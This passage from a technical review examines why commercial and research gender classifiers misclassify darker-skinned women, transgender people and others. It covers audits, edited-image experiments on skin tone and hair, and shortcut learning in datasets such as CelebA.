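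A confidence threshold turns some wrong answers into missing ones. In the 2017 audit, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter people but went down to about 0.75 for darker women. A service that declined to answer for 30% of darker women and 1% of lighter men could have equal error rates on the remaining faces and still work much worse for the women. An error rate for answers above a confidence threshold means little unless the company also publishes how many people in each group fell below it. The 99% figure that Amazon quoted was its recommendation to police for matching faces, and its post recommends no threshold for classifying gender.

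Amazon ran its own test on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and reported no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. But the AWS post gives no error rates and does not separate Black women from Black men. An average over both can hide a large gap between them, as it does for the lipstick rule.

### Transgender and non-binary people

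In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) used people's own descriptions of their gender, whereas the parliament audit recorded gender as an onlooker would perceive it. They examined the design of ten commercial services for facial analysis and image labelling, then tested five of them on 2,450 faces from Instagram posts in which people had stated their gender. The facial-analysis services did consistently worse on transgender people than on others, and none could classify a non-binary person correctly.

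A service that can answer only "male" or "female" is wrong about every non-binary person. More or better training data will not fix this, and neither will removing a shortcut, because the error comes from how the service's makers defined the task.

The classifiers can output the correct label for a transgender woman, so a shortcut could explain why they misclassify her. A model that relies on hair or make-up would do well on some transgender people and badly on others, depending on how they present themselves. A model that relies on the jaw would make different mistakes. Scheuerman and colleagues did not set out to distinguish between such models. People also chose to post the Instagram pictures with a statement about their gender, so the pictures may not resemble those that a shop or an airport would take.

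The image-labelling services were less rigid and often attached several gendered labels to one picture. This avoids a forced choice, but one person can receive contradictory labels.

### Composite faces

In *Face the Facts* (2024), Owens, Freiburger and colleagues examined the faces that classifiers mislabelled, looking for clues to the errors. They gathered 1,492 photographs of people with neutral expressions from seven collections made for psychology research. The people pictured had stated their own gender and race. Between December 2022 and May 2023, the researchers ran the photographs through Amazon's Rekognition, Face++, Kairos and the free software DeepFace.

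Rekognition labelled 98.4% of the faces correctly, Kairos 96.3%, Face++ 93.2% and DeepFace 72.5%. In all four systems, accuracy varied with race among women but not among men, and Black women had the highest error rate. DeepFace mislabelled about four in five Black women. Kairos mislabelled 16 of 180 (9%), compared with 6 of 151 Black men (4%). These results cannot measure progress since 2018, because the new photographs are easier in some respects and the groups are based on race instead of skin type.

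Face++ labelled every man correctly, so all of its roughly 100 mistakes were women labelled as men. Its errors were lopsided in the same way in the 2017 audit. A classifier that makes no errors on one gender could probably be more accurate overall with a different threshold.

To see what the mislabelled people had in common, the researchers aligned the faces using 106 points on each, such as the corners of the eyes. They then averaged the pixels to make one composite of the Black women a system had labelled correctly and another of those it had labelled as men. In the composites for Kairos, the correctly labelled women look lighter than the mislabelled ones, and the mislabelled Black men look lighter than the correctly labelled ones. We would expect this if the classifier used darker skin as evidence that a person was a man. Because the comparison stays within one racial group, it comes closer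 to isolating skin tone than a comparison of Senegal with Finland.

Owens and colleagues conclude that darker skin "underlies" the mislabelling of Black women, which seems too strong. Their composites also suggest differences in face shape and facial hair, as they note. The mislabelled men's composite contains only six people, so one or two unusual faces could change it noticeably. The photographs also come from several laboratories with different cameras and lighting. If a system made more mistakes on one laboratory's pictures and those pictures were darker, the average mislabelled face would look darker even if skin tone had played no part. Composites are useful for identifying a possible cause, but testing it requires changing that feature alone.

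### When the direction of bias changes

Most audits find that gender classifiers perform worse on women than on men, but this depends on the photographs. Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems*, trained or adapted ten versions of three openly available models to predict gender. They tested these with several loss functions on seven sets of faces, making 266 combinations. None of the models was commercial, but the researchers could vary the parts of a system, which auditors of a commercial service cannot do.

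Two of the test sets, one of Hollywood celebrities and one of cricketers, each contain equal numbers of women and men. More than half of the cricketers are from the Global South. The small network was less accurate for men among the celebrities and for women among the cricketers, with every loss function and every change to its architecture. The vision transformers, a larger kind of network, mostly showed the same reversal.

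The claim that a model is biased against women is incomplete without the name of the test set, because a ten-point gap in favour of men on one set does not predict which gender the model will favour on another.

A shortcut would also produce this reversal. A model that relied on make-up and long, styled hair would classify actresses more accurately than women playing cricket. The lipstick rule would also produce the reversal. It classifies 98% of men correctly, so it is more accurate for women when more than 98% of them wear lipstick and more accurate for men otherwise. But the two sets also differ in lighting, headgear and skin tone, and Jaiswal and colleagues suspect that the larger models may have been trained earlier on some of the celebrity pictures.

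They looked at which pixels influenced individual predictions. When the small network predicted "man", the influential pixels were concentrated on the eyebrows, nose, jawline or facial hair. When it predicted "woman", they were spread more widely, mainly over the upper outline of the face. They published few examples, and a map of influential pixels does not show whether the network responded to the shape of a jaw or to the stubble on it.

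Larger models had smaller gaps. The best one, which combines an image model with a language model, averaged at least 90% accuracy, with an average gap of no more than 12 points. The small network's gap reached 40 points in the worst cases, but 12 points is still a lot for a commercial product.

Richer annotations can further narrow down the possible causes of accuracy gaps. Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), published in *Nature* in 2025, contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, all of whom consented and were paid. Its annotations include hairstyle, skin colour, lighting and camera. Some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her", and Sony's researchers traced this to their more varied hairstyles. The parliament photographs had no hair labels, so researchers could not have found this by comparing the four groups.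 The FHIBE tests covered tasks such as face detection and face matching, not commercial gender classifiers, and hairstyle still varied along with people's other characteristics.

### Withdrawn products and the question of harm

Several companies have stopped offering gender classification. IBM left the facial-recognition market in 2020 and shut down the service that the auditors had tested. Google removed the labels "man" and "woman" from its image-labelling service in the same year. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender classifier. When Owens and colleagues ran their tests, the public could still use the classifiers from Amazon, Face++ and Kairos, but not those from Microsoft and IBM. Amazon announced a pause on police use of its facial-recognition products in 2020 but continued to sell gender labels. Microsoft and IBM had improved their classifiers' results for darker-skinned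 women between 2017 and 2018, before withdrawing them, while Amazon had the worst result for this group in the re-audit.

The cause of a gender classifier's errors seems not to matter when deciding whether to buy, sell or ban it. A woman whom a system labels a man suffers the same insult or refusal of service whether the system responded to her skin or her haircut, or was trained on too few images of women like her. An audit that finds 35% errors for one group and under 1% for another is reason enough not to use the classifier on that population, and a company can withdraw it without knowing what went wrong.

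The cause of the errors matters to a company that wants to repair its classifier, and to people the audit did not count separately. If short hair caused the errors, the classifier would also misclassify short-haired white women, but those errors would be hard to notice within a group whose overall error rate is 6%.

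## Experiments that change one feature of a face

Unlike an audit, an edited-image experiment can isolate one feature of a picture. It changes that feature, keeps the rest as constant as possible, and compares a model's outputs before and after. If lightening a woman's skin changes a classifier's output from "man" to "woman", and nothing else in the picture is different, then the classifier was using skin tone.

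Of three experiments on gender classifiers, two found that skin tone had little or no effect on errors, and the third found that lighter skin made classifiers more likely to label a face "woman". The experiments used different pictures, editing methods and outcome measures, and their results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

### Lightening skin in the parliament photographs

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at IBM, tested the gender classifier that IBM offered in August 2018. They assembled their own version of the parliament photographs, with 1,204 portraits from the same six countries, and sorted the people into darker-skinned and lighter-skinned groups. The classifier correctly classified 82.5% of the 212 darker-skinned women, 98.5% of the 296 lighter-skinned women, and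 more than 99% of the men in each group.

To edit the skin, they separated each picture into one channel for brightness and two for colour. Skin in these portraits varied almost entirely in brightness. Their simpler method finds the most common brightness among the skin pixels and adds a constant to move it up or down. This takes milliseconds but can look unnatural. The other method, optimal transport, gives the skin the same spread of brightness values as a chosen target while changing the picture as little as possible. It looks more realistic but takes up to a minute per picture, so they used only ten targets.

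IBM's service returned a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 meant "man". For each darker-skinned woman, the researchers compared her original score with her average score across all lightened versions of her photo. In the table, a negative change means that lightening moved the score towards "woman". *Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, 2019) repeated the test on DEX, a free classifier from ETH Zurich that correctly classified 78.0% of darker-skinned women and 96.7% of lighter-skinned women.

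| Classifier and editing method | Darker-skinned women tested | Score moved by 0.1 or less | Average change in score (95% interval) | Correct only after lightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, brightness shift | 212 | 86.6% | −0.013 to +0.015 | 5 |
| IBM, optimal transport | 212 | 76.6% | −0.071 to −0.003 | 9 |
| DEX, brightness shift | 177 | 80.6% | −0.031 to −0.0005 | 8 |
| DEX, optimal transport | 177 | 70.4% | −0.051 to −0.007 | 10 |

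Lightening the skin corrected nine of the IBM classifier's errors, or about a quarter, since an accuracy of 82.5% means that it mislabelled about 37 of the 212 women (the paper gives 33 elsewhere). These corrections would raise accuracy to 86.8% and narrow the gap with lighter-skinned women from 16 points to just under 12. Lightening also corrected between a fifth and a quarter of DEX's errors. Muthukumar and colleagues nevertheless concluded that skin type has a "minimal effect" on the classifier's decisions. The results are good evidence that skin tone was not the main cause of the gap, but they do not show that it had no effect. Three of the four intervals exclude zero, all in the direction of "woman".

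The counting method could bias the estimate in either direction. The average for each woman includes versions with only slightly lighter skin, which dilutes the effect of the stronger edits. But the papers do not report how many women the classifiers got wrong only after their skin was lightened, and those cases would offset some of the corrections.

Darkening the skin in photos of the lighter-skinned women gives clearer evidence. If skin tone alone caused the 16-point gap, darkening should have added about 47 errors among these 296 women. IBM's classifier made no new errors with one darkening method and two with the other. DEX made two new errors with the first method and six with the second, out of 271 women.

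The 2019 paper is more cautious than the original, offering "initial evidence" that skin type "alone" is not the driver. It notes that the edits ignore lighting, so changing the brightness of skin may also exaggerate or suppress shadows and highlights. It also reports that the software that locates faces before DEX classifies them missed 16.5% of the darker-skinned women and 8.4% of the lighter-skinned women. The experiment left these people out.

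### Hair length, lips and make-up

Muthukumar and colleagues counted 29 women with short hair among the 33 darker-skinned women whom IBM's classifier mislabelled. They sorted all the women by hair length and found large differences in accuracy.

| Hair length | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 75% | 90% |
| Long | 92% | 99.5% |

Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women, at 72% compared with 46%. Combining these shares with the table gives a rough overall accuracy of about 80% for darker-skinned women and 95% for lighter-skinned women, a gap of 15 points. The gap would be 11 points if only 46% of the darker-skinned women had short hair, and 13 points if 72% of the lighter-skinned women did. The difference in hair length therefore accounts for between a sixth and three-tenths of the gap, and the rest is between women with hair of similar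 length. The estimate is loose, partly because the table implies a lower accuracy for lighter-skinned women than the 98.5% that the paper reports overall.

This comparison has the same weakness as an audit, because women with short hair may differ from women with long hair in other ways. The researchers could not find a convincing way to edit hair, so they cropped the portraits to leave only the face and trained new classifiers on cropped celebrity photographs. One classifier, built on features from IBM's own face software, correctly classified 66.3% of darker-skinned women and 80.6% of lighter-skinned women. Another, built on a newer network, had gaps of 15 and 20 percentage points with two settings.

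They concluded that hair was unimportant, but the cropping test does not support this. It shows that a gap of this size can arise when a classifier has no information about hair. Such a classifier has to use other features, but the commercial classifier had that information and may have used it.

Finally, Muthukumar and colleagues looked for the features that were enough for a classifier to recognise someone as a woman. Their method searched each picture for the smallest set of pixels that would produce the same answer on its own. It picked out the lips, eyes and cheeks for women, with the lips often pink or red, and the nose and forehead for men. They suggest that the classifier relied on make-up, which celebrities wear more than most people do, and that differences in lip and cheekbone shape between women of European and African descent explain the gap in accuracy.

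Both suggestions are plausible, but neither is well tested. The study did not check whether removing a woman's lipstick or changing the shape of her cheeks changed the answer. Pixels that are enough to produce an answer on their own do not always determine the answer for the full picture. IBM's service also did not expose its internal workings, so this part of the study used a small network trained on celebrity photographs, and IBM's classifier may have used other features.

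### Matched synthetic faces

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and two colleagues, all affiliated with Amazon Web Services, generated faces from scratch instead of editing photographs. They used StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture of a person who does not exist. Small changes to the numbers produce small changes in the face, so the researchers had to find changes that would lengthen the hair or darken the skin without altering anything else.

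The researchers first generated 5,000 random faces and paid people to rate features such as skin colour, hair length, perceived gender and age. For each feature, they then fitted a simple model that predicted the ratings from the numbers used to generate the face. Each model gives a direction in which to change those numbers to increase or decrease the feature. At first the directions overlapped, so shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The researchers adjusted each direction to be at right angles to those of the other features, which removed most of these unwanted changes.

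The researchers used the corrected directions to generate 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set showed the same underlying face with every combination of lighter or darker skin, short or medium-length hair, and a masculine or feminine appearance. Five people rated every feature of every picture, because the generator did not always produce the intended features. For example, one face meant to look like a woman's looked like a man's to the raters. The study treated the raters' judgement of gender as correct, since a synthetic face has no other gender. The researchers then removed faces that looked fake or ambiguous, and those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 of the 8,000 pictures.

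They tested two gender classifiers of their own, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a collection designed to be balanced by race. They avoided commercial systems because a company can change its product at any time, making the results impossible to reproduce. On a copy of the parliament photographs, both classifiers did much worse on darker-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the matched faces, changing the skin tone did not consistently change the classifiers' error rates, but they made more errors on women with short hair than on women with longer hair.

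To separate the features further, Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds that a classifier gets a face wrong:

log(odds of error) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₇x₁₇

Each x is 1 if the face has a characteristic, such as short hair or a beard, and 0 if not. Each β is the effect of that characteristic with the others held constant. A β of 0.7, for example, would double the odds of an error. Using the human ratings for the x values corrects for some of the generator's mistakes. If lengthening a man's hair also gave him a beard, the regression could attribute part of the effect to the beard. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age all had clear effects on errors, but the effect of skin colour was negligible.

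The same classifiers showed a large gap between skin-tone groups in real photographs but no consistent gap in matched faces, so the researchers attribute the gap to the parliament collection, where women's hair length varies with skin colour. They report that almost no lighter-skinned women in the collection have short hair, whereas Muthukumar and colleagues counted 46%. The two teams evidently defined short hair differently.

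The two explanations lead to different fixes for the training pictures. The audit results suggest adding darker-skinned women, while the matched-face results suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every race.

However, the matched faces hold face shape constant as well as hair length, so they would not reveal errors caused by face shapes that are common in Rwanda or Senegal but rare in the training pictures. The generator may seldom produce such faces, because its own training photographs were skewed towards White people. Balakrishnan and colleagues say they had no way to tell which kinds of face it could not make.

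The generator also made unintended changes. It often added beards to men when lengthening their hair, which may be why longer hair did not increase errors for men. It tended to add earrings when making a darker-skinned face look like a woman's. Earrings are a strong hint about gender, so they may have made darker-skinned women easier to classify and hidden an effect of skin tone. The raters had not recorded earrings, so the regression could not correct for them.

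Part of the difference in error rates between women and men may come from the threshold rather than from any visible feature. At the usual threshold of 0.5, most errors were on women's faces, but a threshold of 0.8 minimised total error.

### Changing skin tone and hue in celebrity photographs

Thong and colleagues used their two-part measure of skin colour, which separates lightness from hue, to edit the 30,000 celebrity photographs in CelebAMask-HQ. They converted each photograph into the numbers that a newer version of the generator, StyleGAN3, would need to produce a similar face. They then changed these numbers to make the skin lighter, darker, redder or yellower. Changing the lightness left the hue about the same, and vice versa. Because converting a photograph already alters it a little, they compared each edited picture with an unedited reconstruction rather than the original.

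The table shows how often four classifiers gave the correct gender. FairFace here means a public classifier trained on the collection of that name.

| Classifier | Women, lighter | Women, unedited | Women, darker | Men, lighter | Men, unedited | Men, darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.8% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 90.7% | 94.8% | 97.7% |
| Microsoft | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 92.6% | 95.8% | 97.7% |
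| Clarifai | 96.0% | 95.3% | 93.0% | 80.1% | 85.9% | 92.2% |
| FairFace | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98.2% | 87.6% | 92.9% | 96.6% |

All four models were more likely to answer "woman" when the skin was lighter and "man" when it was darker, so lightening the skin made them less accurate for men and darkening it made them less accurate for women. This matches the direction of the errors in the audits. Changing the hue had little effect on the gender answers, at most 1.4 points.

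Hue had a much larger effect on smile detection. When the skin was made redder, both Microsoft's and Amazon's systems falsely detected smiles more often. Accuracy for people who were not smiling fell from 80.8% to 69.8% for Microsoft and from 93.7% to 86.4% for Amazon. Making the skin yellower had the opposite effect, and Amazon's system missed more real smiles.

The smile result could be a shortcut, if redder faces smile more often in the companies' training pictures. It could also come from the editing. If redder faces smile more often in the pictures used to find the "redder" direction, then moving a face in that direction may turn up the corners of its mouth slightly, and the classifier would be detecting a real change. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, guarded against this problem in an earlier test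 of a smile detector. To find the direction for a feature such as make-up, they compared faces with and without it, keeping the proportion of smiling faces the same in both groups. Thong and colleagues do not mention such balancing when they describe their skin directions. The same doubt applies to gender, because a generator trained on portraits may have learned that lighter skin goes with make-up or a softer jaw.

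### Occupation labels

Occupation labels are a simpler case than gender labels, because the gender of a face should not affect whether a service tags a photograph "scientist".

In *Gender Slopes*, Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) changed the apparent gender of faces in photographs found by searching the web for 129 occupations. Their editing network has two parts. The first compresses a face into a code, and training removes gender from the code until another network can no longer predict it. The second rebuilds the face from the code and a separate number for gender. Changing that number makes the face look more masculine or feminine. Joo and Kärkkäinen also held constant features that often go with gender, such as smiling and age. They pasted only the edited facial skin back into the photograph, so the hair, clothes and background stayed the same.

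They made seven versions of each face, from very feminine to very masculine, and sent them to labelling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. For each label they calculated a slope:

slope = change in how often the label appears, relative to the neutral face, per step towards "masculine"

The slope for "scientist" at IBM was +0.254. If the fitted line is accurate, IBM's service applied the label about 1.7 times as often one step to the masculine side of neutral as one step to the feminine side. At Clarifai, the slope for "secretary" was −0.273, so the label was about 1.75 times as common on the feminine side. The slopes for "nurse" were also negative at Google, Amazon and IBM, but Amazon's was only −0.031.

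This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the gender-classification experiments provide, because the uniforms and workplaces in the photographs stayed the same and the labels still changed with the face. Joo and Kärkkäinen suggest that the cause may be skewed pictures on the web. In their own search results, 86% of the nurses were women. They did not examine the companies' training data, so this remains a guess. The edits may also have added make-up such as lipstick, so the measured effect of gender could include the effect of make-up. Because the slopes are relative, a label can have a steep slope even if the service hardly ever uses it.

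Effects were generally smaller than for gender when the same test used faces edited to look more Black or more White, although some were large. IBM's service used "scientist" less often as faces became more Black, with a slope of −0.183. Keeping the original hair probably weakens an edit of race more than an edit of gender, so the comparison may understate how much the services respond to race.

### How far the results conflict

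The three experiments on gender classifiers differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Muthukumar and colleagues | Balakrishnan and colleagues | Thong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Parliament portraits | Synthetic faces | Celebrity photographs rebuilt by a generator |
| Edit | Brightness of pixels | Generator | Generator |
| Classifiers | IBM | Two trained by the researchers | Amazon, Microsoft, Clarifai, FairFace |
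| Outcome | Change in score and in answer | Errors, judged against human raters | Accuracy for women and men separately |
| Effect of skin tone | Small | Negligible | Lighter skin favours "woman" |

The studies disagree partly because some measure a classifier's errors and others measure its answers. Suppose that darker skin makes a classifier more likely to answer "man", raising its error rate from 10% to 14% for women and lowering it from 10% to 6% for men. The average stays at 10%. A regression of errors with a single coefficient for skin colour, like the one that Balakrishnan and colleagues used, would show almost no effect, even though the classifier uses skin colour and misclassifies darker-skinned women more often. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Balakrishnan and colleagues also compared error rates within each gender and saw no consistent pattern. But skin colour could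 still have some effect on the answers even if its effect on errors is negligible.

The papers also disagree less about the direction of the effect than their conclusions suggest. When Muthukumar and colleagues lightened skin using optimal transport, the more realistic of their two methods, scores moved towards "woman", as Thong and colleagues also found with lightening.

The experiments differ more in the size of the effect, although this depends on how we measure it. Darkening the celebrities' skin raised Amazon's error rate on women from 0.33% to 1.16%, an increase of less than one percentage point. This is consistent with the finding that skin tone alone cannot produce a 16-point gap. But photographs of actresses are easy to classify, and few of the faces were close enough to the decision boundary for a small change to affect the result. The odds of an error rose by a factor of about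 3.5. The same increase in odds would raise a 10% error rate to about 28%. By comparison, correcting nine of IBM's 37 errors reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.4. Some difference is unsurprising, because the experiments used different classifiers and perhaps edits of different strength. We would also expect a difference if the generator changed more than skin tone.

Even a perfect edit would leave the cause of the bias partly open, because it shows what a trained model responds to but not how it came to respond that way. A lightened portrait of a Rwandan politician still has a face shape that may be rare in the training pictures. If the classifier still misclassifies her, we can rule out the brightness of her skin as the main reason, but a lack of similar faces in the training data could still explain the error. Muthukumar and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and recommend training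 pictures that vary by ethnicity, profession, culture and income.

### What else an edit changes

The main objection to these experiments is that image generators change more than the feature the researcher means to change. A generator learns from photographs in which certain features occur together, and it tends to reproduce those combinations. The beards and earrings in the matched faces are examples, and Thong and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes altered backgrounds and people's gaze.

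It is unclear what a perfect edit of gender or race would be. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) defines the ideal edited picture as one that changes the protected attribute and leaves alone everything the attribute does not cause. Under that definition, an edit from woman to man may add a beard. Whether it should also shorten the hair or remove lipstick depends on whether we think gender causes people to wear their hair and make-up in a certain way, and we cannot determine that from the photographs.

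Denton and colleagues decided not to edit gender at all. They measured how much a smile detector's score changed on average when they altered a visible feature, such as a beard or make-up:

sensitivity = average of (score for edited face − score for original face)

They argued that an edit based on CelebA's label "Male" would change a whole set of features that a narrow group of celebrities happen to share, and would present those features as what gender looks like. They also cited critics who deny that an experimenter can switch race or gender while holding a person constant. This objection is weaker against experiments on skin lightness, which is a visible property of the picture. But those experiments can show only whether a classifier would answer differently if a woman's skin were lighter, not whether it would do so if she were White.

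Newer editing software has not removed the problem. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, gave three current image editors 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as to show the person as a doctor or in a wheelchair. None of the instructions mentioned skin, but between 62% and 71% of each editor's pictures showed lighter skin than the original. This happened to 72–75% of the Indian and Black portraits and 44% of the White ones. AI models scored the pictures, and human raters saw less lightening on average but confirmed the difference between racial groups. A researcher who used one of these editors to shorten a Black woman's hair could easily lighten her skin as well. This would happen less often with a White woman, which would bias the comparison between them.

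One editor changed Black people's apparent race much less when Seo and colleagues added a description of the person's skin, hair and features to the instructions. Researchers sometimes loosen the instructions deliberately. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) restricts edits to the face but lets hairstyle and accessories change if the result would otherwise look odd.

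The measured bias can depend on the editing method. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) tested a classifier that rates faces as attractive or not. With the paper's own editing method, pale skin raised the rating more than any other feature did. With a simpler method used for comparison, the same classifier showed almost no skin-colour bias.

Editing only the brightness of pixels avoids most unwanted changes, but the result can still depend on which pictures are edited. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested four image-quality scoring models that developers use to filter training data and to choose among generated pictures. Xu made the skin up to 15 units lighter or darker on the 100-point lightness scale, in 54 generated pictures and 210 real photographs. In the generated faces, the scores from one model, LAION-Aesthetics, seemed to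 favour darker skin, with a difference of −0.211 between its responses to lightening and darkening. In the real photographs the difference was +0.032, slightly favouring lighter skin.

When software used this model to pick the best of four generated pictures, the choice moved towards darker skin by 26 degrees on the typology-angle scale. With real photographs, the choice did not move detectably. Such a clear reversal was not typical, since only four of Xu's twelve comparisons changed sign and three of those came from one other model. But results on generated faces would not have reliably predicted how any of the four models behaved on photographs.

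The reversal shows that a bias measured on generated faces may not exist in photographs. This is a reason for caution about the matched faces and, to a lesser degree, about celebrity photographs rebuilt by a generator. The reversal does not show that the edit changed extra features, because Xu used the same edit on both kinds of picture.

Xu also tested whether the models' scores changed because of skin colour or because of the editing itself. In real photographs, LAION-Aesthetics gave its highest scores to unedited pictures and lower scores to versions with lighter or darker skin. Changing the brightness of everything except the skin lowered the scores by about as much. A researcher who had only lightened the skin could have wrongly concluded that the model scores light skin lower, when the editing itself had lowered the score.

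In the experiments of Thong and colleagues, lightening and darkening skin had opposite effects on how all four classifiers judged gender. General damage to the pictures would probably have pushed the answers the same way both times, so it probably doesn't explain the results. However, the generator may have made faces more feminine as it made them lighter. Testing the same classifiers on two versions of each photograph, one edited by a generator and one changed only in brightness, would show how much of the effect comes from skin tone.

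## Experiments that train models on a known correlation

Researchers can use edited images to find which features a trained model responds to, but not how training produced that response. To study that, they train their own models on pictures chosen so that an attribute such as gender is correlated with a label such as blond hair. They then test the models on people who break the pattern, such as blond men.

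Some experimenters build the correlation into the data themselves. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted 95% of their water birds onto pictures of water and 95% of their land birds onto pictures of land. With ordinary training, a network correctly classified 97.3% of birds in a test weighted to match the training mix, but only 60.0% for the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately. Because a person's gender is harder to swap than a background, experiments on gender usually start from a correlation that a dataset already contains.

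### Hair colour and gender in CelebA

The standard example is labelling the celebrities in CelebA as "blond" or "not blond". The table gives the group sizes listed in *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024).

| Group | Training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 180 |

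About 24% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2% of the men. In terms of odds:

Women: 22,880 / 71,629 = 0.319

Men: 1,387 / 66,874 = 0.0207

Ratio: 0.319 / 0.0207 = 15.4

The odds that a person is blond are therefore about 15 times higher for women. Most of the women still have darker hair, so gender alone never makes "blond" the best guess, but it changes how strong the evidence from the hair must be. If hair with a given label looks the same on women and men, that evidence must favour blond by 3.1 to 1 for a woman and by 48 to 1 for a man before "blond" is the best guess. If a woman's hair is ambiguous enough that she has a 50% chance of being blond, a man with the same hair has a 6% chance.

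Using equal numbers of blond and non-blond people does not remove the correlation between hair colour and gender. *HSFM* (2026) describes a version of the task balanced this way, and blond men are still a clear minority in it. Discarding non-blond pictures at random raises the odds of being blond by the same factor for women and men, so the odds ratio stays at about 15.

Sagawa and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-50 on the full training set. Its average accuracy on the test set was 94.8%, but its worst-group accuracy, for blond men, was 41.1%. Tuning the training settings raised these to 94.9% and 47.8%. The untuned result for blond men is close to that of Pezeshki and colleagues.

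Average accuracy barely reflects the problem because the group is so small. Blond men make up 0.9% of the test pictures but account for roughly a tenth of the errors, and correcting all of those errors would raise the average by only half a percentage point. The average is also less impressive than it looks, since a program that always answered "not blond" would score 86.7%.

The same network correctly classified 99.9% of the blond men in the training pictures. It had evidently memorised many of them without learning a rule that worked for new ones. When Sagawa and colleagues used a strong penalty on large weights, which makes memorising harder, accuracy for blond men fell to 40.4% on the training pictures and 37.8% on the test pictures. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, the network correctly classified only 25.0% of the blond men in the test set, although its average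 accuracy was already 94.6%. This fits the theory that networks learn the easier cues first and pick up exceptions later, if at all.

### Shortcut or scarcity?

The training set has 16 times as many blond women as blond men, so the network may have been trained on too few blond men. But scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, because the penalty against gradient starvation helped without any new photographs. Sagawa and colleagues also raised worst-group accuracy above 80% by sampling all four groups equally often during training, although this, like the penalty, may make the network more likely to label anyone blond.

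Poor photographs are unlikely to explain the errors on blond men. *SpurLens* (2025) tested Qwen2-VL, a general-purpose model that answers questions about pictures, by asking it whether each person had blond hair. Without training on this task, it correctly identified 96.63% of the blond men and 98.28% of the blond women. Qwen2-VL may apply "blond" more loosely than CelebA's labels do, which would raise both figures. But they differ by less than two percentage points, so the pictures of blond men evidently contain enough information to identify their hair colour.

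*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) tests the link with gender more directly. The researchers altered pictures to change the output of an ordinarily trained hair classifier, and checked whether the output of a separate "male" classifier also changed. As expected, changes that made a face more "blond" made it less "male". But the relative change was only −0.052, which is surprisingly small for a network that misses more than half of blond men, possibly because most of the alteration was to the hair itself.

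As in the audits, sorting the errors by group cannot show which visible feature caused them. A network that labelled people "blond" only if they had long hair or wore lipstick would miss the same men.

Models trained on data with weaker correlations can also have uneven error rates for women and men. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) describes a model trained to classify CelebA faces as old or young. Women made up 39.5% of the old group but 55.0% of the model's mistakes on it, and men made up 31.6% of the young group but 57.1% of the mistakes. Old women were misclassified nearly twice as often as old men, and young men nearly three times as often as young women. The odds of being labelled young were only about 3.3 times higher for women than for men, compared with 15 times for being labelled blond. However, annotators may also judge age differently for women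 and men, in which case some of these mistakes would be errors in the labels.

### A race-linked cue in the same task

Experimenters decide in advance which attribute to test, so they can miss other shortcuts. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) found signs of a shortcut involving race in CelebA.

They started with a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a method that makes its internal features easier to interpret. They kept those features fixed and trained only a final layer to separate blond from brown hair. Then they picked the features that contributed most to each answer, ranked the pictures by how strongly each feature responded, and made heatmaps of the regions that triggered it.

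Some of these features responded to faces instead of hair. The people in the highest-ranked pictures appeared to be of one race, and those in the lowest-ranked pictures of another. The researchers concluded that a model might associate brown skin with brown hair, and would then probably fail on people with brown skin and blond hair. Many researchers had used CelebA to study a gender shortcut, but Wang, Moayeri and colleagues believed they were the first to report this skin-colour shortcut.

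The evidence for skin colour is much weaker than for gender, because it consists of a few ranked pictures and heatmaps, with no error rates. A feature that responds to a face may respond to its shape or the lighting as well as to skin colour. The ranking also does not show how often the cue changes an answer.

Measuring the errors would take new annotations, because CelebA has no label for race and its closest label, "pale skin", is unreliable. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the dataset and counted how often the two copies had different labels. Dividing this count by the number of conflicts expected from random labelling gives a score where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means no better than chance. The score was 0.005 for "male", 0.083 for "blond hair" and 0.308 for "pale skin".

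### Bias amplification in everyday pictures

CelebA contains portraits of celebrities, with labels that describe their faces. Photographs of everyday scenes contain many more things that can correlate with gender. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied two collections of such photographs: imSitu, which labels activities and who is doing them, and COCO, which labels 80 kinds of object. They examined whether a trained model would reproduce the correlations in its training pictures or exaggerate them.

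For each activity or object they calculated a bias score. For women and cooking, it is

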